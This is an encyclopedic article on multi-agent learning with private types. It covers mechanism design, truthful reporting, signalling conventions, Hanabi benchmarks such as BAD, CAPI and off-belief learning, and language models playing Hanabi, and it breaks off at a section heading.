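# Cooperation among learning agents with private types: truthful reporting and information disclosure

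## Private types, public actions and the two problems they create

Cooperation among learning agents with private types requires several agents, which may be programs, robots or people, to find a good joint course of action. Each agent privately knows something that bears on the choice, such as its own costs or the card in its hand. Economists call this knowledge the agent's type. All the agents can see one another's actions. The theory comes from machine learning and economics. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how agents come to act well together through experience. Mechanism design studies which rules give self-interested parties a reason to reveal what they know.

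### From one learner to many

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The state then changes, partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

The formal version is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a starting distribution and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares it symbol by symbol with the stochastic game, its counterpart for several agents, and finds two differences. The single action becomes a list of simultaneous actions, one per agent, and the single reward becomes a list of rewards. These differences cause most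 of the subject's difficulty, because each agent's best policy now depends on policies that the other agents are still adjusting.

The game theorist John Harsanyi introduced a way to model private types in 1967. Before play begins, a type is drawn at random for each agent from a probability distribution called the common prior. All agents know this distribution and know that the others know it, but each sees only its own type. A stochastic game that starts with such a draw is a Bayesian stochastic game. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) uses this model. In traffic, for example, the state is the position of the cars and an agent's type is its destination.

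In symbols, agent $i$ has a type $\theta_i$, which chance draws from a prior $P_i$. In state $s$ the agents choose actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, agent $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s, a; \theta_i)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. A policy $\pi_i(s, \theta_i)$ picks agent $i$'s action from the state, which everyone sees, and from the type, which only agent $i$ sees. A joint policy $\pi$ is one such rule per agent. From step 0 to step $H$, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$, agent $i$ collects

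$$r_i(s_0, a_0; \theta_i) + \gamma\, r_i(s_1, a_1; \theta_i) + \dots + \gamma^H\, r_i(s_H, a_H; \theta_i).$$

When the types are $\theta$, the value of the joint policy to agent $i$ is the average of this sum over the environment's randomness.

An agent that knows only its own type has to average its payoff over the types the other agents might have. A joint policy is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no agent, whatever its type, can raise that average by changing only its own policy.

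In this version, an agent's reward depends only on its own type, so other agents' types affect its reward only through their actions. A team with one shared reward needs the more general form $r(s, a; \theta)$, in which the reward depends on every agent's type.

### Two plans and one private value

The smallest interesting case has one state and one step. Two agents jointly choose plan A or plan B. Plan A gives agent 1 a value of either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and only agent 1 knows which. Plan B gives agent 2 a value of 2. Each plan gives the other agent 0.

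The best rule picks A when the value is 3 and B when it is 1. It yields an average total of $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2.5$. Always choosing A yields $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2$, always choosing B also yields 2, and so does any lottery between them. Using agent 1's private knowledge therefore raises the average total by 0.5.

Now suppose each agent cares only about its own reward. A planner, which is any human or program that collects reports and chooses a plan based on them, asks agent 1 for its value. If its value is 3, agent 1 reports 3 and gets a reward of 3. If its value is 1, an honest report leads to plan B and a reward of 0, while claiming 3 leads to plan A and a reward of 1. Agent 1 therefore claims 3 in both cases, and the total drops to 2.

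Randomizing the choice does not help. Let $p(3)$ and $p(1)$ be the probabilities that the planner picks A after a report of 3 and a report of 1. Agent 1 reports a high value honestly only if $3p(3) \ge 3p(1)$, and a low value honestly only if $p(1) \ge p(3)$. Both conditions hold only when $p(3) = p(1)$, which means the planner ignores the report.

If both agents instead receive the total, agent 1 no longer benefits from lying. When its value is 1, reporting truthfully leads to plan B and a reward of 2 for each agent, while claiming 3 leads to plan A and a reward of only 1 for each.

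### Why a shared reward removes the motive to lie

The point holds for every common-payoff game, that is, every game in which all agents receive the same reward. Write $u(o, \theta)$ for the common payoff of outcome $o$ when the true types are $\theta$. The planner takes the reports $\hat\theta$ at face value and picks an outcome $f(\hat\theta)$ that maximises $u(o, \hat\theta)$. Suppose that everyone except agent $i$ reports truthfully, and write $\theta_{-i}$ for their types. For any false report $\theta_i'$,

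$$u\big(f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}),\, \theta\big) \;\le\; \max_o u(o, \theta) \;=\; u\big(f(\theta),\, \theta\big).$$

A false report can only move the planner from the best outcome to another outcome it could have chosen. The inequality holds for each possible $\theta_{-i}$, so it also holds on average under any prior, and truthful reporting is a best response. When the agents carry out the plan themselves, following it is also a best response for the same reason, because an agent that deviates only produces another joint action that the planner could have chosen. If the planner has learned imperfectly but its outcome is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every list of types, no false report gains more than $\varepsilon$.

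The weak point is the assumption that the other agents are truthful and that somebody is listening. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in, a receiver tries to match it, and both earn 1 if the receiver succeeds. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. A channel with two symbols can raise this to 1, but the code works equally well with the symbols swapped, so two pairs trained separately will often end up with incompatible codes. There is also an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, in which the symbols mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. Neither party can improve on it alone, since the sender gains nothing by sending informative symbols to a receiver who ignores them.

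Babbling can also occur in the A-or-B example. Suppose both agents receive the total, and agent 2 chooses after a message from agent 1 but always picks B. Agent 1 then loses nothing by sending noise, because no message changes the choice, and agent 2 loses nothing by always picking B, because the message is noise. They earn 2 when they could earn 2.5, even though neither has an incentive to deceive the other.

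Private types create two problems. In the coordination problem, every agent wants the information used, but one of them has to convey it in a form the others interpret correctly. In the incentive problem, some agent gains if the information is distorted or withheld. Shared rewards remove the incentive problem but not the coordination problem.

### How learners fare with each problem

Some theory on the coordination problem is encouraging. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state and favours the messages with high estimates. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally. When the two want the same thing, learning leads away from babbling, and in the baseline calibration every stable outcome achieves at least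 98 per cent of the surplus from full revelation. The remaining surplus can be unattainable because the sender has to experiment. The receiver allows for the chance that a message was an experiment and reacts cautiously, the sender learns to exaggerate to offset the caution, and states at the ends of the range end up sharing a message.

It is a strong assumption, however, that the receiver already knows the sender's policy. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), where both sides learn, pairs of agents reached the maximum reward even though they interpreted the signals differently about half the time. When a third agent joined a pair with different interpretations, the group could not return to optimal behaviour. Groups with shared interpretations did recover when a fourth agent joined. Maximum reward in one fixed pair is therefore weak evidence that the two agents share a language.

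Learners can fail to coordinate even when no agent has a type. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. They get 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, 4 if both choose the third, −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who is still choosing at random, the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Two agents that learn independently end up choosing the third action and receive 4, while a central controller would get 10 immediately.

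The incentive problem worsens as the agents' preferences diverge. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, a sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's action to exceed it by a bias $b$, while the receiver wants to match it exactly. In equilibrium the sender can only convey which of $N$ intervals contains the number, and the largest possible $N$ is the largest integer with $2bN(N-1) < 1$. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, a bias of 0.1 allows at most two, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the sender's message conveys no information.

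The bound applies to behaviour that has settled, so Garrido-Merchán's reading of it as "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed" seems too strong for agents that keep learning. Calvano and colleagues prove that with any such bias their learning sender has no stable outcome. In their simulations, the sender keeps inflating its messages, the receiver keeps discounting them, and the code cycles without settling. The code still carries a lot of information, and both parties do better than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria.

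### Two meanings of "cooperative"

In reinforcement learning, the confusing term "cooperative" usually means that the agents share a reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it this way for teams in which each agent acts on its own local view and the whole team receives one reward. The usual model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

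*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any agents that could jointly improve their welfare but cannot easily do so. A shared reward is then an extreme case, and most cases involve mixed motives, where trust and deception matter. The A-or-B example with separate rewards is cooperative in this broad sense because one agent can gain without the other losing. A coin flip between the plans gives each agent an average of 1, while the best rule raises agent 1's average to 1.5 and keeps agent 2's at 1.

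### Rules under which honesty pays

When agents' rewards differ, the planner uses a mechanism, an announced rule that maps reports to outcomes. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes the central requirement, incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting its type, or by disobeying instructions when it controls its own actions, as long as the other agents are honest and obedient. A second requirement, individual rationality, is that every agent does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

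Trained mechanisms rarely meet either condition exactly, so Guresti and colleagues define approximate versions. For truthful reporting, they require that an agent's average gain from the best combination of a false report and a different policy be at most a small $\varepsilon$. For participation, they compare taking part with keeping one's type private and playing a best response to whatever the mechanism recommends to the others, since an agent that opts out still acts alongside them.

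In Myerson's example, an object is worth 0 or 80 to a seller and 100 or 20 to a buyer, each value with probability one half. A mediator uses the seemingly fair rule of setting the price halfway between the two reported values. A seller with value 0 who reports it truthfully gets a price of 10 or 50, for an average profit of 30. If that seller claims 80 instead, the sale goes through only half the time, but at a price of 90, so lying raises the average profit to 45.

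Myerson's solution makes exaggeration risky. If only one trader reports an eager type (0 for the seller, 100 for the buyer), the mediator allows the sale with probability 5/6 and leaves that trader a margin of 20. A larger margin would violate the participation condition by driving the reluctant trader away. An eager seller now expects 33.33 from either honesty or lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. However, this rule also makes a worthwhile sale fail one time in twelve.

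The repair also depends on keeping reports sealed. If the seller with value 0 hears the buyer report 100 before making its own report, its expected payoff is 66.67 from claiming 80 and 50 from reporting truthfully. A mechanism that works with sealed reports can therefore fail when agents see one another's moves.

More elaborate procedures, such as haggling or several rounds of offers, cannot avoid such losses, because of the revelation principle. It states that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of a direct mechanism, in which agents only report their types and honesty is an equilibrium. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) gives a short proof. Suppose that in an equilibrium of some mechanism, an agent of type $t$ sends the message $m(t)$. In a new mechanism, agents report their types, and the report $t'$ has the same result as the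 message $m(t')$ had in the old one. If type $t$ could gain by reporting $t'$, it could already have gained by sending $m(t')$ in the old mechanism, so the old behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. In the A-or-B example with separate rewards, therefore, no procedure gets more than 2 in equilibrium as long as the agents can only talk.

The principle has conditions. When agents pick up new private information over many periods, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the result only if the reports include whatever private history an agent needs to reproduce its original strategy. The other condition concerns which equilibrium the agents play. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example in which two agents each lose 1 if exactly one of them lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so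 is both lying, which is worse for the planner. Whitmeyer proves that truthful direct mechanisms are good enough in every environment only for a planner who assumes the agents will play the planner's favourite equilibrium. A more cautious planner can do better in the example by offering each agent one extra message that pays more than any lie but less than the truth. This matters for learning agents because nothing in their training makes them pick the equilibrium the planner had in mind.

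### Reports, costly actions and evidence

An agent's private information can become public through reports, actions or evidence. A report is a claim that may be false, and making it does not itself lower the agent's payoff. An agent can also signal its type by taking a visible action that would be worthwhile for one type but not for another. Everyone who sees the action can then revise the public belief, which is the probability distribution over types given only what everyone has seen. Finally, an agent can disclose evidence, such as a document or a test result, which it can withhold but cannot forge.

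In the A-or-B example with separate rewards, reports alone yield 2. Now suppose agent 1 can publicly destroy some of its own wealth before the planner chooses, and the planner picks A only if the loss is large enough. Plan A is worth 1 to the low type and 3 to the high type, so a required loss of just over 1 deters the low type but is still worthwhile for the high type. The planner learns the truth, but the total is about $\tfrac12 (3 - 1) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2$, because the destroyed wealth cancels the whole gain. If agent 1 instead gave the same amount to agent 2, no wealth would be lost. This motivates VCG payments, which charge each agent for the loss that its presence causes to the others.

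Evidence solves this problem. If agent 1's value is 3, it shows the proof and gets plan A. If its value is 1, it has nothing to show, so the planner correctly infers the low value from its silence and picks B. The total is 2.5 without any payment. This works because the type with good news wants to disclose it and nobody else can stop it. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (2023) examines groups that must decide together whether to show their results to an outside observer. Full disclosure is always an equilibrium there, since the observer would take silence as very bad news about every member. But unless each member can disclose alone, there are also equilibria in which the team withholds some results.

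## One shared reward: small Hanabi games and the public belief

When agents share a reward, only the coordination problem remains. Often they can communicate only through their ordinary moves in the task. Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The main difficulty already arises in a game with only two moves.

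### A trap in a two-move game

Player 1 sees one of two equally likely cards and plays L, which gives the team a reward of 1, or R, which gives 0. Player 2 sees the move but not the card, then guesses the card. A correct guess gives the team 4.

If Player 1 always plays L, the move carries no information, so Player 2 guesses right half the time and the team earns $1 + 2 = 3$ on average. If Player 1 always plays R, the team earns 2. If Player 1 plays L with card 1 and R with card 2, Player 2 can infer the card from the move, and the team earns $\tfrac12 + 4 = 4.5$. The reverse code earns the same.

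Now suppose the players learn separately and have settled on "always L, ignore it", where Player 1 always plays L and Player 2 guesses card 1 whatever it sees. If Player 1 switches to R, the shared reward falls by 1 and the guess stays the same. If Player 2 changes its guess, it is still right half the time. Neither player can raise the reward by changing alone, although the team earns 1.5 less than it could.

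The trap persists under some noise. Suppose Player 2 guesses card 1 with probability $q_L$ after L and $q_R$ after R. With card 1, Player 1 does better with R only if $4q_R > 1 + 4q_L$, that is, if $q_R$ exceeds $q_L$ by more than ¼. With card 2, it does better with R only if $q_L$ exceeds $q_R$ by more than ¼. If the two probabilities differ by less than ¼, L is better with both cards. Player 2 has no reason to move them apart as long as Player 1 plays R equally rarely with both cards, for instance only as a random experiment.

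The players can escape this trap. Player 2 is indifferent between its guesses, so $q_L$ and $q_R$ can drift, and if they differ by more than ¼, Player 1 has a reason to use R with one of the cards. How often a pair gets stuck therefore depends on how the players learn.

### Learners that do not know of each other

Such traps also occur without private cards. *Characterizing Oblivious Common-Reward Multi-Player Bandits* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2026) studies learners that see only their own choice and the shared reward, and do not know that other learners exist. The paper's motivating case is an AI system whose separately controlled parts all adapt to one end-to-end score. Each learner keeps a numerical preference for every option and picks options with higher preferences more often. After each round, it raises the preference for the option it chose, in proportion to the reward, and lowers the others.

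Li and colleagues prove that, on average, these separate updates together follow the gradient of the team's expected reward. With suitable step sizes, the learners get close to a point where this gradient is zero, though the expected reward there may not be the highest possible.

In their example, two learners have three options each. Their shared reward is 1 if both choose the third option, 0.9 if neither does, and 0 if exactly one does. Let $q_2$ be the probability that the second learner chooses the third option. That option gives the first learner an average reward of $q_2$, while either of the others gives $0.9(1 - q_2)$. The third option is better only if $q_2 > 9/19$, or about 0.47. If both learners start by choosing each option with equal probability, $q_2 = 1/3$, so the third option gives 0.33 and the others give 0.6. Both learners therefore move away from the best outcome. If their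 learning steps are small enough and shrink over time, they end up in the 0.9 outcome with probability at least one half.

The loss here is only 0.1, but it can be much larger. If the safe outcome gives a reward of $v$ instead of 0.9, then by the same calculation a uniform start leads away from the best option whenever $v$ is above 0.5.

Li and colleagues also give conditions under which the learners do reach the optimum. One is that only a single combination of choices yields any reward. Another is that each learner's best option beats its alternatives by a fixed margin whatever the others do. The two-move card game meets neither condition, since R is worth playing only if Player 2 interprets it correctly.

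### Planning from public information alone

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, avoid the trap by treating the team as a single decision-maker. In their common information approach, they imagine a coordinator that sees only what all the players see. Because the coordinator does not know Player 1's card, it chooses a prescription, a rule that gives an action for each card Player 1 might hold. Player 1 then applies the rule to its actual card. The two-move game has four prescriptions for Player 1: always L, always R, and the two codes.

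Since everyone knows the prescription, the action reveals something about the card. Let $b(\theta)$ be the public belief that the agents' types are $\theta$, and let $\gamma$ be the prescription for agent $i$. After agent $i$ plays $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new public belief

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\gamma(\theta_i) = a]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\gamma(\theta'_i) = a]},$$

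where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The update removes every type that would have led to a different action and scales up the rest. If the hidden state changes between moves, a further step applies the transition probabilities.

The meaning of a move therefore depends on what the agent would have done with other cards. If the agent always plays L, seeing L leaves the belief that it holds card 1 at ½, but if it plays L only with card 1, seeing L raises that belief to 1.

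The result is a decision process for one agent. Its state is the public belief, along with anything else that is public. Its action is a list $\Gamma$ of prescriptions, one per agent, and its reward is the team's reward averaged over the belief. Leaving out the public state to keep the notation short, the best achievable value from step $t$ on is

$$V_t(b) = \max_{\Gamma} \Big[ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, r(\Gamma(\theta);\theta) + \sum_a P(a \mid b, \Gamma)\, V_{t+1}(b^{\Gamma,a}) \Big],$$

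where $P(a \mid b, \Gamma)$ is the probability of seeing action $a$ and $b^{\Gamma,a}$ is the belief after seeing it. One solves this backwards from the last step.

In the two-move game, Player 2 does best by guessing the likelier card. If $b$ is the believed probability of card 1, the last step is worth $V_2(b) = 4\max(b, 1-b)$. At the first step, "always L" is worth $1 + V_2(\tfrac12) = 3$, "always R" is worth $0 + V_2(\tfrac12) = 2$, and either code is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V_2(1) + \tfrac12 V_2(0) = 4.5$. The coordinator compares 3 with 4.5, so it does not get stuck at "always L".

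The team does not need an actual coordinator, because each agent can run its own copy of the coordinator's program. All copies receive the same public information, so they produce the same prescriptions. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the best plan for the coordinator is also the best joint policy for the team. Given the public history, each agent's part of any joint policy is a map from private information to actions, which is a prescription the coordinator could issue. Conversely, the agents can work out all past prescriptions from the public history, so they can carry out any coordinator's plan without talking.

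The approach also shortens the search. In one of their examples, two agents each see one common bit and one private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each agent has $2^4 = 16$ possible policies, so a brute-force search checks 256 pairs. The coordinator checks 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the common bit, or 32 in total.

However, the agents must run the same program, including its tie-breaking rule. Both codes in the card game are worth 4.5, but if Player 1 uses one and Player 2 decodes with the other, every guess is wrong and the team earns 0.5. The agents also need to know the game well enough to update the belief. Garrido-Merchán classifies the approach as an exact reduction to a single-agent problem, but cautions that a reduction valid for planning may be unusable for learning. If the agents have separate rewards, one may have a reason to depart from its prescription,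 which would make the public belief wrong.

### Six tiny games

In *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters for learning on the Tiny Hanabi Suite, six games by Neil Burch and Nolan Bard that have the same form as the two-move game. Each player gets a private card, Player 1 acts in public, Player 2 responds, and a table gives the common payoff. The games have two or three possible cards per player and two or three actions.

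One of the games shows especially well why learners are drawn to safe play. If both players choose their middle action, they earn 8 whatever the cards are. They can earn 10 every time, but only if Player 1 signals its card, playing its third action when it holds the first card and its first action when it holds the second, and Player 2 uses both this signal and its own card to choose an action. The reverse code yields only 7.5 on average, and the team gets 5 if Player 1 always plays its first action. Separate learners that try only part of a code will usually earn less than 8.

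Sokota and colleagues compared Q-learning on public beliefs with five other methods, tuning each over nine hyperparameter settings and averaging over 32 runs. All the methods stored their values in tables, so the results do not depend on how well a neural network trains.

| Method | Main idea | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on public beliefs | One learner chooses prescriptions | 6 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | Each agent reacts less to bad surprises than to good ones | 4 |
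| Value decomposition | The team's value is a sum of one term per agent | 4 |
| Simplified action decoding | Agents show partners their intended action in training | 4 |
| Independent Q-learning | Each agent treats the others as part of the environment | 3 |
| Independent actor-critic | Separate policies share a central value estimate in training | 1 |

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses a conflict between exploring and communicating. If Player 1 follows the code but chooses at random 20 per cent of the time, the probability of card 2 after R is only 0.9, because the move may have been random. During training, the method therefore shows partners both the action the agent takes and the one it currently estimates to be best. This makes the signal clear again, but the agents still have to find a good code.

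The winning version of Q-learning had the game's probabilities for updating the belief, and it chose whole prescriptions, so it could change both halves of a code at once. Another version ranked near the bottom, so the comparison does not show that Q-learning is a better learning rule.

### CAPI and the cost of prescriptions

The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of agents and private states. If each of $N$ agents has $|S|$ possible private states and $|A|$ actions, the coordinator has roughly $|A|^{N|S|}$ choices at each decision. In Trade Comm, the larger of Sokota and colleagues' test games, two players each receive one of 12 items. Each in turn says one of 12 words, and then both privately request one of the 144 possible trades. They earn 1 if both request the trade that matches their actual items, and 0 otherwise. The first speaker alone has $12^{12}$ prescriptions,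 or almost nine trillion.

Their algorithm, cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), examines a sample of prescriptions at each decision:

1. From the current public belief, CAPI's policy computes a probability for every action in every private state.
2. CAPI uses these probabilities to draw $K$ lists of prescriptions, or takes the $K$ most likely lists. $K$ was 10,000 in the experiments.
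3. For each list, it computes the expected immediate reward, the public beliefs that could follow and their probabilities.
4. A neural network estimates the value of each of these beliefs. CAPI averages the estimates and adds the immediate reward to give the list a score.
5. It trains the policy towards the list with the highest score, and the value network towards that score.
6. It plays the highest-scoring list or, when exploring, a random one from the sample.

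The first step saves a great deal of memory. Because the policy treats private states separately, it needs only $|A| \cdot N \cdot |S|$ numbers, or 144 for the first speaker in Trade Comm. But choices made separately can conflict, for example by giving two items the same word. Only about one in 18,600 random codes gives every item its own word. Even 10,000 samples from an untrained policy often contain no perfect code, so CAPI has to improve gradually from partial ones.

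CAPI solved Trade Comm in 30 of 32 runs and came close in the other two. Apart from public-belief Q-learning, none of the five methods from the Tiny Hanabi comparison ever solved it. Two of them barely beat $1/144$, the best possible score without coordination. The second game was a small version of bridge with 12 possible hands per player, in which each bid both describes a hand and leaves fewer bids available. CAPI solved it in 18 of 32 runs, and the others never did.

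CAPI needed 2,000 episodes of Trade Comm and the other methods had up to 100 million, but these counts are not comparable, because a CAPI episode plays out every possible public course of the game and scores thousands of prescriptions. CAPI also has to work through every private state, so it cannot handle full Hanabi.

### Full Hanabi with approximate beliefs

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of eight hint tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. A player's type here is what it can see of the other hands. With two players, there are about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of starting hands, far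 too many for an exact public belief.

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made the common information approach work at this size by approximating the belief. Their method, usually called BAD, keeps a separate probability distribution for each card position. The probability that a position holds a certain card is proportional to

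$$(\text{unseen copies}) \times (\text{1 if the hints allow it, otherwise 0}) \times (\text{likelihood of past actions}).$$

To estimate the last factor, BAD samples thousands of possible hands from the belief and checks which of them would have led to the observed action under the prescription. Treating the positions separately ignores that two positions cannot hold the same copy of a card. BAD partly corrects this by repeatedly subtracting the copies that the other positions probably hold.

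BAD's agents have to try random prescriptions to learn, but a partner needs to know which prescription is in use to interpret an action. The agents therefore share a random seed, so that the prescription varies from one occasion to the next but all agents draw the same one, and the partner knows it even when it is new.

BAD averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 two-player games and got a perfect score in 58.6 per cent of them. The best earlier hand-written program averaged 23.37. The explicit belief accounts for only part of BAD's success, since the best of Foerster and colleagues' networks without Bayesian inference from actions reached 23.919. In all these figures, a team that makes three wrong plays keeps its points. Under the strict rule, which scores such a game as zero, BAD averages 23.917.

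BAD's agents invented conventions. A hint of "red" or "yellow" usually meant that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour, and in over 80 per cent of cases the partner played that card next. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the information came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

The approximations hurt performance on small games. According to Sokota and colleagues, BAD fails to solve the game described above with the safe payoff of 8, although that game is small enough to solve by brute force.

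### Playing with strangers

A convention helps only if the partner knows it. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tested this by pairing agents from separate training runs of the same method (cross-play) and by pairing agents with a bot that imitates human players. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi.

| Method | With itself | Cross-play | With the human-like bot |
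|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified action decoding | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents trained with simplified action decoding played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but failed almost completely with agents they had not trained with. Their network architecture was different, but that can hardly explain a drop of 21 points. Other-play prevents agents from basing codes on interchangeable labels, such as the colours in Hanabi, but someone has to specify which labels are interchangeable.

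Off-belief learning instead changes how an agent interprets past moves. It starts from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually random play. The new policy $\pi_1$ chooses the best action on the assumption that all past moves came from $\pi_0$ and all future moves will come from $\pi_1$. If agent $i$ has seen the history $\tau_i$, its estimate of future reward is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau_i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big],$$

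where $B_{\pi_0}(\tau_i)$ is the distribution over full histories $\tau$ that the agent would infer if everyone had played $\pi_0$. A random player's choice to give a hint reveals nothing, but a card that the hint calls green is still green. Level 1 therefore relies only on literal facts. It can still give useful hints, because it expects the partner to act sensibly on those facts.

Level 2 repeats the procedure with level 1 in place of $\pi_0$, so it assumes that partners have been sharing useful facts. Each higher level builds on the one below it in the same way. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has a unique solution in turn-based games if the policy includes a little randomness. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same conventions, which fits the small gap between the first two columns of the table. Higher levels can score worse with some partners. With a bot that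 relied on number hints, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

The two-move card game shows the drawback of this caution. If Player 2 assumes that Player 1 moved at random, it learns nothing about the card from that move, so Player 1 should play L and collect the reward of 1. At level 1, therefore, Player 1 always plays L and Player 2 ignores the move. Higher levels play the same way, because the level below plays L with either card.

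For strangers, however, the trap is a sensible outcome because it pays 3. If Player 1 instead picks one of the two codes at random and Player 2 picks a way to decode it at random, they match half the time and earn $\tfrac12 \cdot 4.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 = 2.5$ on average. The trap is a failure only for partners who could have agreed on a code.

Partners who share a poor convention can sometimes escape it without a new agreement. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice stands on a balcony above Bob and can see whether his lever would release a trampoline or a tiger. Existing learning methods usually settle on Alice never jumping and Bob never pulling the lever. But if Alice did jump, Bob could infer that the lever releases a trampoline, since jumping would otherwise make no sense.

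Their algorithm, IMPROVISED, looks for such moves. It considers an action $a_1$ that the convention never uses, together with a response $a_2$, and chooses the pair that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1 \sim b}\,\max\big[\,q(b, \theta_1, a_1, a_2),\; q(b, \theta_1)\,\big].$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the first player's type, the first $q$ is the expected reward if both players deviate, and the second $q$ is the reward from following the convention. The first player deviates only when its type makes deviating worthwhile. Both players can compute the best pair from the public belief if there are no ties.

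Suppose the known convention in the card game is that Player 1 always plays L and Player 2 always guesses card 1. The team does better if Player 1 instead plays R when it has card 2, and Player 2 responds to R by guessing card 2. The team then earns 4 instead of 1 with card 2, and still earns 5 with card 1. The average is 4.5, the best possible value. The same reasoning works in full Hanabi, where IMPROVISED was the first method to produce the finesse. In this expert play, a seemingly misleading hint to one player prompts another to play the card that makes the hint true.

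### Language models at the table

Language models have not been trained together on a private code, and most were probably trained on text about Hanabi. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them in teams of two to five, with ten games per model and team size. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced humans score roughly 18 to 23, and a generalist agent trained specifically for Hanabi scores at least 20 with two to four players. The scoring also favored the language models, because teams that lost all their lives kept their points, whereas the off-belief learning scores above follow the strict rule. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

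Results for the same model also vary with the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 6 points in two-player games in an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt.

Part of the difficulty is keeping track of what everyone knows. In one condition, the game software listed which cards each player could still hold, given the hints so far. In another, the models had to work out the possible cards themselves and carry their own notes from turn to turn. Without the list, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, Grok-3-mini 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 lower each. The list covers only the literal content of hints, so the models had to infer the intentions behind moves in both conditions.

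Mixed teams avoided the collapse in scores that is common when separately trained Hanabi agents play together. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini gave scores in between, and even in five-player teams the replacement added about 1.7 points. The two models may share enough ordinary Hanabi conventions to understand each other, but this is only one pair of models, and neither plays at a level that depends on elaborate codes. A team score also cannot show whether partners understood a hint or were lucky, so *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) adds a separate score for how well models infer the reasons behind hints and what their partners think.

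Ramesh and colleagues improved the play of a model with 4 billion parameters by training it with reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples, in which a language model had rated every possible move. When the model had the software's list of possible cards, its average Hanabi score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3. The same training raised its success rate from about 61 to 72 per cent in a different cooperative game, in which ten agents who cannot see one another's guesses must make their numbers add up to a hidden target. The ratings reward good moves in general, whereas other training methods directly reward a message for how much it tells the partner.

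## Repeated play without a planner: herding, hiding and honest reports

When each agent has its own reward, a move that reveals what an agent knows can harm that agent. The agents in this section have private types and see one another's actions, but no planner collects payments from them. They may conceal what they know, or stop acting on it. Repetition makes concealment more tempting, because once others learn something, they can exploit it in every later round. But repetition also allows some remedies that don't require payments.

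### Hiding an ability

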